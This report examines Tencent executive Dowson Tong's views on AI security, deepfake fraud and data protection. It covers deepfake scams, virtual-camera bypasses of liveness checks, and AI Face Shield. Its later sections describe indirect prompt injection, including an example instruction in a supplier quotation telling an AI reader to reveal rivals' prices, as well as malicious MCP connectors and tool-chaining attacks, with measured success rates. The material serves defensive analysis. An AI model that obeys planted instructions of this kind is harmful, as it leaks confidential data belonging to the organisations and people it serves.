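# Dowson Tong on AI security, deepfakes and data protection

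## Who Dowson Tong is and why he speaks about security

Dowson Tong (汤道生, Tang Daosheng in pinyin) is a senior executive vice president of Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging apps WeChat and QQ, and chief executive of its Cloud and Smart Industries Group (CSIG), which sells cloud computing, AI and security services to organisations. He built his career in engineering and consumer products rather than security research, and his public remarks are mostly about AI products and how companies use them. He discusses security as a condition for using AI, arguing that companies want the technology and mainly need a safe way to use it.

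Before Tencent, he worked on servers and applications at Oracle and led the development of large email systems at Sendmail, according to One Giant Leap's profile, *Dowson Tong*. He joined Tencent in 2005, according to the Singapore FinTech Festival's speaker biography, *Dowson Tong*, and went on to run the Social Network Group, the division responsible for QQ. Since 2018 he has led CSIG, whose customers include banks, carmakers, hospitals, schools and retailers. Since 2025 he has also been responsible for several consumer products, including the chatbot Yuanbao, QQ Browser and Tencent Docs, according to Tencent's official biography, *TONG Taosang (Dowson Tong)*. He therefore sells protection to other organisations and also runs products that need it.

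### How Tencent came to sell security

Tencent's security work began with consumer software. In an undated brochure, 腾讯安全 (Tencent Security, the brand for this business) traces its history to 2006, when Tencent released QQ Doctor, a program for protecting personal computers. A phone version followed in 2011. Tencent began hosting a security conference, the CSS summit, in 2015 and set up a joint laboratory for research into attacks and defences in 2016.

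In a reorganisation on 30 September 2018, which Tencent calls "930", the company formed CSIG, put Tong in charge and brought its security businesses together so that work for consumers and work for organisations would run side by side. In May 2019 Tencent Security adopted the slogan "strategic security officer" for industries going digital. It pitched banks and ministries on the idea that Tencent had spent some twenty years fighting criminals on its own services and could now use that experience to protect others. It came to sell firewalls, software against data leaks, face verification and fraud control for lenders.

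Much of the brochure is advertising. For instance, Tencent Security claims to have the world's largest security database but gives no figure or source. Its researchers' wins at Pwn2Own, a contest in which hackers break into current devices and software, are more credible because the judges are from outside the company. The business is certainly large, with more than 3,500 people in Tencent's security teams by September 2020, according to a trade report, 通信世界网's *CSS聚焦新基建 腾讯发布云原生安全体系 助力客户备战云上“主战场”* (2020).

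### The terms and the threats

A deepfake is an image, video or voice that AI has made or altered to pass as a real person. A large model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is an AI model trained on very large amounts of data. Tencent's is called Hunyuan. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, files and other software. If you ask about last month's sales, a chatbot can only work from what you give it, while an agent may query the sales database, build the report and send it to your manager.

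That last difference changes the security problem a good deal. *防新型网络攻击，中国启动“磐石之盾”* (马, 2026) reports that Zhao Zhiguo, a vice-chairman of the Internet Society of China and former chief engineer of the industry ministry, explained why at a security conference in June 2026. An agent decides and acts, he said, so the danger extends beyond technical failure to decisions that nobody controls. Systems that trust whoever holds the right identity may stop working when software signs contracts and makes payments as a person would, and it becomes unclear who is responsible for the result. Zhao also warned that as agents spread into factories, finance and energy, one flaw could set off a chain of failures across networks and industries.

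Tong and his colleagues speak about four threats:

- Deepfake fraud: a criminal uses a synthetic face or voice to fool a person or an identity check.
- Attacks on models and agents: someone feeds the system text, files or add-ons that make it work for the attacker.
- Data leakage: confidential material escapes through the AI systems that an organisation builds or uses.
- AI-assisted hacking: attackers use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in ordinary software faster than they could by hand.

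### Security as a condition of adoption

Tong made his clearest statement of the general position in October 2026, when he took reporters' questions at Tencent's annual Global Digital Ecosystem Summit. The fullest record is an edited transcript, 界面新闻's *对话腾讯汤道生* (2026). A reporter asked how anyone could tell whether AI really makes companies more productive. Tong offered two tests: whether users would give up what AI now does for them, and whether the savings and new income cover the bill for tokens, the units of text by which suppliers charge for a model's work. He judged that AI already passes in office work. He then brought up security, which the question had not mentioned. He said he hears from more companies that they very much want to use AI and that "the key is how to build a secure environment", which is what he and they talk about more.

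Tong was describing conversations and gave no count of companies. The companies he talks to are presumably already dealing with Tencent, and many of them will have decided to buy something. A company that has ruled AI out, for security or any other reason, is less likely to be in his sample.

In his keynote at the same summit, however, he said the biggest problem for companies adopting agents is "too many breakpoints", as 财经网's *腾讯汤道生：WorkBuddy 将开放架构，支持企业自建 Agent 网络* (2026) reported. He meant that people, tools, systems and data do not connect, so the model never gets enough information about the business to be useful. On its face, this is a different diagnosis that does not involve security.

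The two fit together because the connection to company data that makes an agent useful also gives it something to leak or damage. Tong came close to saying this in the interview when he discussed sensitive data. He said a database does not itself contain all the business rules about which employee may see what, so it is a poor idea to rely entirely on one general agent to access it for everyone. He expects agents to pass information to one another instead, with proper authorisation. In the keynote he described matching controls, under which the company manages an agent's identity alongside its other access permissions, records every operation, encrypts private data throughout and blocks high-risk actions outright. The report ends with a line that, from the context, is his: "Only when security does not give way to efficiency can innovation go further."

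Tong announced at the summit that the company edition of WorkBuddy, Tencent's office agent, had reached half of China's 500 largest companies since its launch in March 2026. If so, worries about security did not stop many of them from starting, though the figure does not distinguish a company where one team is trying the product from one where everybody depends on it. Tencent's own numbers therefore seem to contradict the strong reading of the claim, that companies will not adopt AI until they feel secure. They are consistent with a weaker reading, that security determines how much data and authority a company gives an agent once it has one.

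Tong held this position before the current AI products existed. On 11 September 2020, at a CSS summit held jointly with that year's Ecosystem Summit, he called security the "base" (底座) of industrial digitalisation. He said every organisation needed a security system suited to the digital age, one that focuses on data and protects it at each stage through which it flows. He was speaking at the launch of a set of cloud security products. Six years later, he made nearly the same argument about agents.

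An argument from the same summit helps defend Tong against the suspicion that his message follows whatever Tencent is selling. Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued there that security problems accompany particular technologies and that no general-purpose defence exists. 环球网's *腾讯副总裁丁珂对话方滨兴院士* (2020) records him saying that anyone who wants to defend a technology, or become "immune" to its dangers, must first understand where it is naturally weak. If Fang is right, somebody has to make the case for security again with every new technology, and Tong shouldn't be faulted for doing so.

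Between 2020 and the October interview, he mostly mentioned security in his speeches as one feature among several. In May 2025 he said that Tencent's tools let companies build agents that "understand the business, can execute tasks, deliver results, and ensure strong security", as Zhang (2025) put it in *Tencent Focuses on LLMs, Agents, Infrastructure, and Knowledge Bases*. At Davos in January 2026 he focused on choice, saying that customers want to pick their own models and that Tencent's tools should work with any of them, according to a Tencent Cloud press release (2026).

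In Shanghai that March he described an agent called Claw running in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system. Tencent could start more than ten thousand sandboxes within a minute and destroy each after use, according to a news flash, GMT8 Press' *Tencent's Tang Daosheng* (2026). He also recommended them for making model training more efficient, so safety was only part of their appeal. These few speeches are thin evidence that security went from an item on a list to the question customers care about most. The difference may come from the setting, since the October remark answered a question about companies' experience, which a keynote launching products does not have to address.

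### What Tencent stands to gain

CSIG nearly cancelled the project behind WorkBuddy during an earlier round of cost-cutting. By the third quarter of 2026, WorkBuddy had 32.4 million monthly users, according to the research firm QuestMobile, cited by 胡 (2026) in *对话腾讯汤道生*.

In June 2026 Tong told reporters that agents like WorkBuddy were still in an investment phase and that Tencent had set the team no commercial target, though he saw a clear business model in selling to companies (earlier interview, also 界面新闻's *对话腾讯汤道生*, 2026). When a reporter asked in October whether there was now a target, Tong said he was still not pressing the team to hit a number. But he said that partners who help customers install the product cannot work for free and that serving more users costs more. Tencent had therefore begun to earn a little, he said, especially from companies, by meeting their needs for security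 and for monitoring and managing agents. 胡 gives the remark in nearly identical words.

In the same sitting, Tong said that companies' main question about AI is how to use it securely, and that security is among the first things they pay Tencent for. He was open about the connection, and described the income as small and as a way to sustain the service. Tencent's commercial interest in security probably extends beyond that income. WorkBuddy's customers can choose their own models, agents and messaging software. They can also take their skills, the add-on instructions that give an agent new abilities, with them if they leave, since Tong says these are just text. When a reporter asked what would then keep a customer from leaving, Tong cited the breadth of an open platform. The permissions, logs and blocking rules around the agents may also keep customers, since a company would have to rebuild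 them elsewhere, though this is an inference about the product and not something Tong said.

But a supplier also sees the threats and its customers' worries at first hand, and Tong has reasons for concern that come from running Tencent's own products. He said in October that WeChat needs a more independent AI design than WorkBuddy, partly because personal chats are extremely sensitive and partly because the app serves more than a billion people. Programming is another source of concern. In a June conversation with Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, published in translation as Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026), Tong said that AI now generates the vast majority of code. By October he was describing the strain this puts on software testers, who must combine several times as much code without letting through bugs or security holes. His account is more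 credible because this is an awkward problem for a seller of AI coding tools to admit.

Some people outside Tencent share the concern. Zhao's warning about agents is broader than anything Tong said in the October interview. Zhao spoke for an industry association, but the conference was less neutral than he was. Its chairman, Zhou Hongyi, founded the security company 360, which gains from alarm much as Tencent does. None of this makes Tong's account of his customers false. His commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt claims that Tencent's own products solve the problem, which need more support than a seller's word.

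### Tong's words and his colleagues'

Little of the detail comes from Tong himself. At the 2020 summit his reported contribution was a single sentence. Ding Ke, a Tencent vice-president, made the full case, arguing among other things that moving to the cloud, which is what CSIG sells, is the best answer to security problems in the digital age. In 2026 the detail again came from a colleague. On 15 September Zhu Dianjun, another vice-president, described Tencent's protections for models and agents stage by stage at a forum in Jinan (赵, 2026, *腾讯朱殿君：模型能力越强，安全责任越重*). Zhu summed up agent security as visible, controllable, trustworthy and traceable. Six weeks later Tong's keynote promised agents whose behaviour is controllable, whose work is traceable and whose data is manageable. The overlap suggests that this is company language, which either man might have used.

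The October interview is the best guide to what Tong thinks, because he was answering questions rather than launching products, even if editors tidied the transcript. His remarks on security there concern customers, costs and the handling of sensitive data. Explanations of how attacks work, and how defences are supposed to stop them, come mostly from his colleagues and Tencent's product documents.

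## Deepfake fraud and identity checks

Tong may have discussed face-swapping or voice cloning in public, but the detailed statements on deepfake fraud again come from his colleagues and Tencent's product documents.

The fullest of them is *Mitigating the risks of AI face-swapping fraud in financial services*, an undated article for bankers by two Tencent researchers, Chen and Yao. They argue that the technology used to make fake faces is also the best means of detecting them, and that banks should also share intelligence and educate customers. Diao (2025), in *Analysis of Legal Issues Related to Personalized Synthetic Content*, described tools for making personalised voices and video as rapidly maturing. Diao, a vice-president in Tencent's legal department, was discussing AI covers of singers' songs and the law on synthetic media, not theft. Tencent has also earned money from the technology.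 The OECD's *Tencent Launches Deepfake Digital Clone Service in China* (2023) lists as a hazard a Tencent Cloud service that made digital clones of people for $145.

### Deceiving a person

Hong Kong police received a report of the best-known case at the end of January 2024. An employee had sent criminals about HK$200 million (roughly US$26 million) after a video meeting with a fake chief financial officer. *LCQ9*, a written answer from the Hong Kong Government to the legislature in June 2024, contains the police account.

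Someone posing as the finance chief of the company's UK head office emailed the employee an invitation to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The police believe the fraudsters had made the meeting beforehand, using video clips and voice recordings of the real finance chief that they found online. The employee joined and took instructions. The fraudster then ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment orders by instant message. The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* reports that the employee made 15 transfers to five local accounts within a week, and that the fraudsters had told other staff to attend the meeting as well.

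The police say the employee and the people on the screen did not interact. The deepfake played a fairly small part in the fraud, which was to make the emails and messages around it believable. One unscripted question might have exposed it, but a junior employee in a confidential meeting with the finance chief is unlikely to ask one. The fraud relied heavily on rank and secrecy, which fraudsters used long before AI.

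Later fraudsters used the same method. In May 2024, a fake boss held a video conference of nearly 30 minutes with an employee of a Hong Kong trading company, who sent almost HK$4 million. *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) described a fake prime minister of Singapore who joined a Zoom call and helped defraud a man of US$3.8 million.

China's Ministry of State Security warned in July 2026 that commercial services can now clone a voice from only three to five seconds of speech, where they once needed tens of minutes. A voice message or a short answer to a phone call is enough. Criminals collect samples of a relative's voice, generate a plea about a car crash or an illness, and ask for money. According to 王 (2026), in *耳听”可能真的“为虚” AI语音技术滥用该如何应对？*, the ministry added that people who have had no warning recognise good synthetic speech less than half the time. It cited research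 for this without naming any, so the figure is hard to assess. A Hong Kong man lost more than US$1.2 million to WhatsApp voice notes in what seemed to be his father's voice, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not blindly trust voice messages’*.

It is unclear how common deepfake fraud is. A Hong Kong legislator who asked about it in June 2024 cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in a year, while the police had recorded three cases. Both could be right, since a small number can grow tenfold and some victims never learn that a face was fake. Police in mainland China solved 258,000 telecom and online fraud cases in 2025, according to 钛媒体's *我被AI诈骗盯上了*, but that total covers all methods, not only deepfakes.

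The Hong Kong police advise people to ask the caller to turn their head, to test them with questions and to phone back before paying. The head-turning test is likely to become the least reliable of these checks, because criminals can already make fake faces move. Phoning back on a known number works no matter how good the fake is.

Tencent contributes mostly through public education and policing. Through the Guardian Project, it works with industry associations and governments to raise awareness of online crime and helps law enforcement pursue fraud. WeChat also removes fake celebrities who advertise products. Deng reported in *WeChat targets deepfake celebrity scams in latest crackdown* that WeChat deleted 532 items and closed 209 accounts in one early crackdown. One video account had shown the infectious-disease doctor Zhang Wenhong promoting protein bars, which he denied doing. For an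 app with more than a billion users, 532 items is a small number, and it includes only what WeChat found.

### Deceiving a machine

When someone opens a bank account on a phone, they usually photograph an identity card and then look into the camera. Face matching compares their face with the photograph on the card. Liveness detection checks that a real person, not a picture, recording or synthetic face, is in front of the camera. A good deepfake of the cardholder will pass face matching, so the bank has to rely on liveness detection and any further checks to catch it.

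A criminal can attack that check by showing the camera a printed photograph, a mask, or a video playing on a second phone. The camera is then filming a physical object, which leaves clues. Paper is flat, and screens reflect light and produce faint interference patterns. Liveness detection looks for these clues, and many systems also ask the user to blink or turn their head, which a photograph cannot do.

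A criminal can also bypass the physical camera by using a virtual one, a program that appears to other software as a camera but supplies a video file. Security engineers call this an injection attack. Because the app receives the fake directly, the attack removes most of the physical clues that liveness detection relies on, such as paper, a screen or glare.

Police in Jiaozhou, in Shandong province, broke up such an operation in June 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026) reports that the group bought names, national identity numbers and photographs on encrypted messaging apps for less than two dollars a person. It used AI to turn each photograph into a video of the person blinking and moving their head, the movements a liveness check requires. It then used virtual camera software to feed the videos into the identity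 checks of large social media and short-video apps. The group allegedly registered and sold more than 80,000 verified accounts, which buyers used to get around posting limits and steer people to gambling and pornography sites.

The photographs may come from identity checks. Many outside verification programs keep complete, unencrypted face images when they should store only a mathematical summary of the face, according to Chinese media reports cited by ChinaTechNews. If those images leak, forgers can use them, and the people pictured can't change their faces as they would a password.

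Other criminals have used forged faces to obtain money directly. OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026) records the case of a university student in Changsha who bought face-forging tools online and made face videos that passed payment platforms' checks. With the help of fraud and money-laundering groups, the scheme took more than 50,000 yuan from victims' bank accounts, and the student went to prison. In Hong Kong, police arrested nine people in August 2023 over a syndicate suspected of applying for online loans with stolen identities and a face-swapping program. The sum involved was HK$200,000, a thousandth of what the fake finance chief obtained a few months later. In these cases, the large single losses came from deceiving people, and fooling automated checks brought in less each time, though the Jiaozhou case shows how often a gang can repeat it.

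### What AI Face Shield does

Tencent Cloud launched AI Face Shield in March 2025 to supplement the identity checks that banks, payment companies, insurers and phone operators already run. Tencent Cloud's *eKYC-AI Face Shield Launch Announcement* (2025) describes a service that takes in an image or video and returns a risk assessment and the suspected type of attack. The bank then decides whether to let the customer through, block the transaction, repeat the check or pass the case to its staff.

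Its main work is forgery detection, which checks whether software made or altered the face in a picture. Because it examines the picture itself, rather than the scene in front of the camera as liveness detection does, it can still be used when a criminal has bypassed the camera.

Chen and Yao list the clues that such a system combines. In a single image, it checks for mismatched skin texture and for edges where a swapped face meets the original head. In a video, it checks for pixels that jitter from frame to frame. It also breaks the image down into coarse and fine patterns, because generators often leave traces in the finest detail, which the eye misses. Text descriptions of which part of a face is forged, and by what method, help the model connect the clues.

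A detector trained on known forgeries may miss a new kind. Chen and Yao describe a method meant to reduce this problem. Engineers train a model to reconstruct only real faces, so it makes larger errors when it reconstructs a forged one. The size of these errors helps reveal the forgery. In principle, the method needs no examples of the particular forgery.

AI Face Shield also compares checks with one another. If dozens of supposedly unrelated applicants have the same wall behind them, the same shirt or the same lighting, the system groups them as a likely organised attack. This should work well against a gang that makes its videos from one template, but not against a single forger with a single target, because there would be no similar checks to group.

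Every performance figure for these products comes from Tencent, and most don't measure what a buyer would want to know. Tencent Cloud says its Youtu Lab trained the system with more than 200 forgery techniques and millions of samples, but the launch notice doesn't include the rate of forgeries caught or of genuine users wrongly flagged. Ant International, an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, told Fortune (2025) that it had identified over 150 types of deepfake attack, so a catalogue of this size is not unusual. Chen and Yao cite 99.80% accuracy for Tencent's identity-check product on Labelled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs that researchers use to test whether software can tell if two pictures show the same person. A good deepfake passes this face-matching step, so the score doesn't measure how well the product detects deepfakes.

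The closest figure to a detection rate is Tencent Cloud's claim, in the advertising banner *腾讯AI防诈黑科技!拦截99%+深度伪造攻击!*, that Tencent blocks more than 99% of deepfake attacks. Even if that is true, a bank needs more than that.

### Why a good detector still raises false alarms

Suppose a bank runs one million identity checks, 1,000 of which are forged. Its detector catches 99% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine users. These numbers are invented, but a detector this accurate would be good.

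The detector flags 990 of the 1,000 forgeries. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,000 genuine users, which is 4,995 people. Of the 5,985 alerts, only about one in six is correct. If the bank blocks everyone the detector flags, it turns away about five honest customers for each criminal. This happens because forgeries are rare, and the proportion of correct alerts falls further as they become rarer. With 100 forgeries in the million, only about one in fifty alerts would be correct.

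A bank does better to add a different kind of information than to make the detector less sensitive, which would let more forgeries pass. Suppose 90% of forgeries come from a suspicious device, such as a phone that has already opened forty accounts or one running a virtual camera, and only 2% of genuine users have such a device. Of the 5,985 alerts, 891 forgeries and about 100 genuine users would then come from suspicious devices. About nine in ten of these alerts are forgeries, so the bank can reasonably block them. The other alerts include 99 forgeries and about 4,900 genuine customers, so a second check or a phone call is fairer than a refusal.

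The calculation assumes that the two signals are independent. It would be inaccurate if a gang bought clean phones, or if a large group of honest customers had old and oddly configured ones. That is a reason to add further signals, such as what the customer does next. A new account that immediately tries to borrow the maximum and send it abroad looks different from one that receives a salary.

Tencent sells this combination too. Tencent Cloud (2025) says its Risk Solutions business combines identity checks, credit risk and behavioural biometrics, meaning patterns in how a person types or handles a phone. The research firm Forrester named it a leader among nine fraud-management suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region. This is outside evidence that the product is competitive, but Forrester assessed fraud management as a whole, and customer feedback earned a lower rating of "Above Average".

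The company's other figures need some care, and none of them isolates deepfakes. It says the system has flagged more than 50 million suspicious transactions, but a flagged transaction isn't necessarily fraudulent, as the example shows. It also reports a 20% improvement on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how well a score separates two groups. If 60% of fraudsters and 10% of honest customers fall below some cut-off, and no other cut-off separates them better, the statistic is 50 points. A 20% improvement would raise it to 60, which is useful but doesn't mean 20% less fraud. The company's most concrete claim is that one bank's credit card centre has avoided 260 million yuan in losses since 2023 by identifying fraudulent loan applicants. These were apparently 0.2% of all applicants, so fraud there was nearly as rare as in the example.

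### Whether detectors can keep up

Xin and Wang (2026), in *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?*, argue that deepfake detectors are in a perpetual race with generators. Earlier tools caught fakes by their unnatural edges, inconsistencies between frames and distorted proportions, but those defects are rapidly disappearing as generators improve. Each detector update addresses techniques that are already known. Fakes that contain genuine footage are even harder to detect because it is difficult to tell where the forgery begins.

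Chen and Yao list two of those vanishing defects, the edges and the inconsistent frames, among the things that detectors like Tencent's examine, so the objection applies to Tencent fairly directly.

Tencent Cloud says its detector also changes: it keeps learning, sorts new attacks into groups automatically and draws on billions of requests a day to spot new patterns. This is an advantage over a tool that a bank installs and never updates. But the system can be retrained only on attacks that somebody has noticed, and the forgeries most worth learning from are the ones it missed. The reconstruction method partly avoids this problem, at least until generators produce faces that a model can rebuild as easily as real ones.

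Neither side supports its case with test results. Xin and Wang reason from how detectors work, and Tencent Cloud describes its training. A useful test would use forgeries from a generator new to the detector, include some fed in through a virtual camera, and report false alarms as well as correct detections. Without such a test, a bank has little reason to believe that a rate of 99% would hold for the next generator.

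Xin and Wang would rely more on labels attached when AI content is made. China's rules now require these labels, but a fraudster has every reason to leave them off. For identity checks, examining the device is probably more promising, because a virtual camera is just as detectable when its video is perfect. Tencent Cloud offers AI Face Shield through software that runs inside a bank's own app, where such a check is possible, but the launch notice lists no test of the camera itself. Criminals can also adapt to device checks, for instance by modifying a phone so that the app accepts a virtual camera as the real one.

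## Attacks on models and agents, and the leakage of data

A company that uses AI has to worry about the documents it puts in, as well as forged faces, which can cost a bank money even if the bank uses no AI. Suppose a manufacturer keeps a confidential list of what it pays each supplier. The list can leak, sometimes without any attack, if the manufacturer trains a model on it, lets a model consult it to answer questions, or lets an agent pass it to another program.

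In his October 2026 interview, Tong discussed who should have access to sensitive data but did not go into how attackers manipulate models. Zhu Dianjun covered more of the technical side in his September speech in Jinan, but Zhao's report of the speech has no figures on how well Tencent's protections work. The available measurements come from Tencent Zhuque Lab, which Tencent's Security Platform Department set up in 2019 to study attacks on AI, and from academics who tested the lab's software.

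### Training on the document

A model can memorise passages from its training data and reproduce them. If the manufacturer trains an internal chatbot on the price list, an employee in another department may be able to get the prices by asking it. A thief could also copy the training files or the finished model.

Zhu said Tencent sets up isolated zones to separate the data used for cleaning, training and running a model. This should help against theft, since someone who breaks into the chatbot's servers shouldn't find the training files there. It doesn't help with memorisation, because whatever the model has learned is still in it when it is moved out of the zone. The manufacturer would usually do better to keep the list out of training and let the model look it up, so that the manufacturer can check who is asking and delete the list when it wants to.

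### Consulting the document

When a model looks something up, the text sits in the computer's memory while the model works. An administrator at the cloud company, or an intruder with the same powers, might read it there. Tencent therefore runs models in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a computer where software can process data without the rest of the machine reading it. Customers then have less need to trust Tencent's staff. But the model's answer still leaves that environment, and the hardware can't check whether the person reading it is entitled to see the information it contains, such as prices.

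Tong addresses this gap with his point that a database lacks many of the rules about who may see what. If the manufacturer connected WorkBuddy directly to its purchasing database, every query might go through the same authorised account, whoever was asking. A junior salesperson could then get the same answer as the head of purchasing.

In 界面新闻's transcript, Tong's example of agents exchanging information instead was WorkBuddy and the agent in WeCom, Tencent's workplace messaging app. He implied that the agent closest to the data would hold the rules about who may see it.

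This design is sound if ordinary software enforces those rules before any data reaches a model, but much weaker if the rules are only instructions to the model. *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents* (Chaudhuri, 2025) presented tests in which agents leaked sensitive information unrelated to their tasks, and found that standing instructions to the model were an ineffective remedy. Those were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Tong's keynote promise to put agents under the company's own permission system suggests that he intends software to enforce the rules.

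Tong gave two reasons for WeChat's separate design, the sensitivity of chats and the number of users, but only the first is about privacy. On the second, he said that WeChat could not sustainably do what WorkBuddy does and give everyone a model with over a trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. That reason is about cost, because a smaller model is cheaper to run but its size doesn't protect anybody's chats.

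### Instructions hidden in the text

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model acts for the attacker. This works because the model receives the user's request and the documents it consults as one run of text, and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from any others. For example, a supplier could hide an instruction in a quotation for any AI that reads it to include rival suppliers' prices in its reply. The employee who asked for a summary of the quotation might never see the instruction.

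In this indirect form, the instructions arrive through a web page, document or database. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Top 10 MCP vulnerabilities of 2025* (2025) lists it first and describes it as one of the hardest risks to defend against.

Tencent's main defence here is a firewall that checks what goes into a model and what comes out. Zhu said it also protects against theft of computing power, unauthorised use of programming interfaces and attacks that flood a system with traffic. Such a filter should catch familiar attack phrases in the input and recognisable secrets, such as identity numbers, in the output. New wording is harder to catch because an attacker can make a hidden instruction look like any other sentence. Output checks can likewise miss a secret that looks like ordinary text, such as a reply saying that one supplier charges a third less than another.

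Zhu's speech includes no blocking rate for the firewall, but Tencent Zhuque Lab has measured how often such attacks work on an agent. Its *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (2026) covers 14,560 runs on an agent that can read web pages and documents, use tools and load add-ons. One type of attack, labelled "fake completion", succeeded 17.0% of the time when it arrived as text. The 83% failure rate offers a defender little reassurance, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker who planted ten such texts would succeed at least once about 84% of the time. Repeated attempts on the same agent probably aren't independent, so the real figure could be a good deal lower.

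Tencent's own products have similar problems. The lab also attacks AI systems built by Tencent's business teams, and "almost every time, we find issues", according to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *[Open Source] A.I.G Releases Agent Security Drill SKILL* (2026). These exercises are meant to find problems before criminals do, but they show that even the teams with the easiest access to Tencent's security experts don't get it right the first time.

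### Passing the document to a tool

A hidden instruction that would make a chatbot give a bad answer may make an agent send a company's price list to someone outside. Tong wants companies to give agents more information and access. In his keynote, he said that agents could use staff messages, documents and meeting records in WeCom within authorised limits, and could connect to systems for planning and customer records, 财经网 reported. Each connection adds a route by which company data could leak. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯的Agent生态，在造一种“看得见全局”的AI* (2026) similarly notes that a company's agents raise questions about permissions, data flows and responsibility for mistakes.

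Zhu described a sandbox that limits what an agent may do and blocks abnormal operations as they happen. If a hidden instruction tells the agent to search the rest of the computer, the sandbox can block the search. But an agent that writes to suppliers must be allowed to send email, so it can email the price list while staying within the sandbox's limits.

Zhu said companies should approve tools one by one, which deals with some of these cases and also helps to keep permissions under control. An agent that only summarises contracts doesn't need email, and without it the instruction to send the list fails. This is probably the most dependable protection he described, because it works even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. But an agent with few tools can't do much, and employees who get approval requests all day tend to approve them.

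Tencent also keeps records of what agents do. Investigators can use them to see which agent opened the price list, on whose behalf, and where the list went. The records may also deter a dishonest employee, but they can't undo a leak.

### Faulty connectors

Many agents use their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI to outside software. Tong recommended it in his keynote for linking agents to company systems. Anyone can write an MCP server, the connector between an agent and a tool. Some of these servers are badly written, and a few are malicious.

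In 2025 Zhuque Lab scanned thousands of these connectors, from public marketplaces and from Tencent's internal business, and reported more than 4,000 security problems, including passwords left in the code, missing identity checks and tool descriptions with hidden instructions for the model. The lab also described connectors that turn malicious after the user has approved them. In its example, a weather tool works normally three times and then starts sending out details of the user's system.

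The lab used AI-Infra-Guard, its free, open-source scanner, which *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. For well-known software, the scanner compares the installed version with more than 1,400 rules about known flaws. Fixed rules don't work for a connector nobody has examined before, so a large model reads the code and descriptions and looks for anything dangerous. This exposes the scanner itself to prompt injection, so its designers have it treat everything it reads as untrusted.

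The lab's article on the 4,000 problems includes no error rate, but two academic groups have since tested the scanner. For *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 120 malicious connectors, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. Tencent's scanner reliably found malicious code and launch commands but did worse on subtly misleading text. Each scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes, and the results were unstable. A rival scanner, mcp-scan, caught only four of the 120.

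That result only partly supports the lab's case for its approach. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *When AI Learns to Backstab* (2026) argues that firewalls and antivirus programs are nearly powerless against threats written in ordinary language, so defenders should use AI to scan AI. The AI scanner beat the pattern-based one, but it was weakest on deceptive language, where the lab says a new method is most needed.

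The more recent test is reported in *Agent Smith in Action* (2026). Zha, Li and colleagues ran version 2.6 of Tencent's scanner on 100 real connectors and tried to reproduce each reported problem on an isolated machine. They confirmed 70 of the scanner's 191 reports (36.65%). The scanner often flagged harmless behaviour, for instance by treating ordinary error messages as leaks.

If the same rate applied to the 2025 scan, only about 1,500 of the 4,000 problems would be real. That is a rough estimate at best, because the connectors were different and the lab may have used another version or checked its results by hand. Zha and colleagues were also testing their own scanner, for which they confirmed 124 of 150 reports, so they had some interest in how the comparison came out. But Tencent's scanner found 43 real flaws in individual tools that theirs missed, while theirs found 78 that Tencent's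 missed, and both found another 27. Tencent's scanner thus found 70 of the 148 flaws, so a careful company would run both.

Tencent's scanner reported nothing about combinations of tools. For example, one tool might write files and another run a limited set of commands. Each looks acceptable alone, but an attacker may be able to use the first to write a file that makes the second do something it would otherwise block. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 such cases in nine of the 100 connectors. When they used only the last tool in each chain, the attack failed all 19 times. Zhu's tool-by-tool permissions have the same problem, since a manager could reasonably approve both tools.

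Scanning before installation is also limited because a connector can behave differently later, as the weather tool illustrates. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test of a Cisco scanner that examines only the list of tools a connector advertises. The scanner flagged 15.9% of malicious sessions and 16.3% of the others, so its warnings didn't help identify malicious sessions in that sample. Tencent's scanner also examines the code and should do better, but it can't examine code that a connector downloads after the scan.

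### OpenClaw and the market for skills

OpenClaw, which Chinese users nicknamed the "lobster", is an open-source agent that runs in the background on a person's own computer and carries out tasks for them, as Fudan University's *Interprets the Vision and Governance of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) explains. It became a craze in China in early 2026, which Tencent encouraged. The company's free installation event on 6 March drew a large crowd, according to Cheng, in *Tencent gets bolder with agentic AI as OpenClaw sparks hype and competition*. Three days later, news emerged that Tencent was testing QClaw, a version of the agent that works through WeChat and QQ.

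A national database had recorded 82 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw by 9 March, according to GMT8 Press' *Tencent responds to safety concerns about "lobster" products* (2026). The OECD's *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* (2026) records data leaks and attackers taking control of users' systems. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reports that on 11 March the industry ministry, through its vulnerability database, told users to limit the agent's exposure to the internet and give it as few privileges as possible.

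On 13 March, a week after the installation event, Tencent released a new version of its PC Manager program with protection for agents. Its "lobster manager" runs agents in a sandbox, scans for vulnerabilities and records what they do, among more than 30 functions, according to DoNews. Two days later Tencent became an official sponsor of OpenClaw, and on 22 March WeChat released a plugin that let people give the agent instructions from a chat window.

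Tencent was therefore promoting a risky product and offering to make it safer in the same month. It also earns some money from companies' security needs, as Tong acknowledged in October. The installation event looks bad because it came before the sandbox, while the WeChat plugin looks better because it came after. In the company's defence, OpenClaw was already popular, and people who were going to install it anyway were better off with a sandbox. The functions also fit the ministry's advice fairly well, but how much they helped is unknown, because the number of functions doesn't measure how many attacks they stopped.

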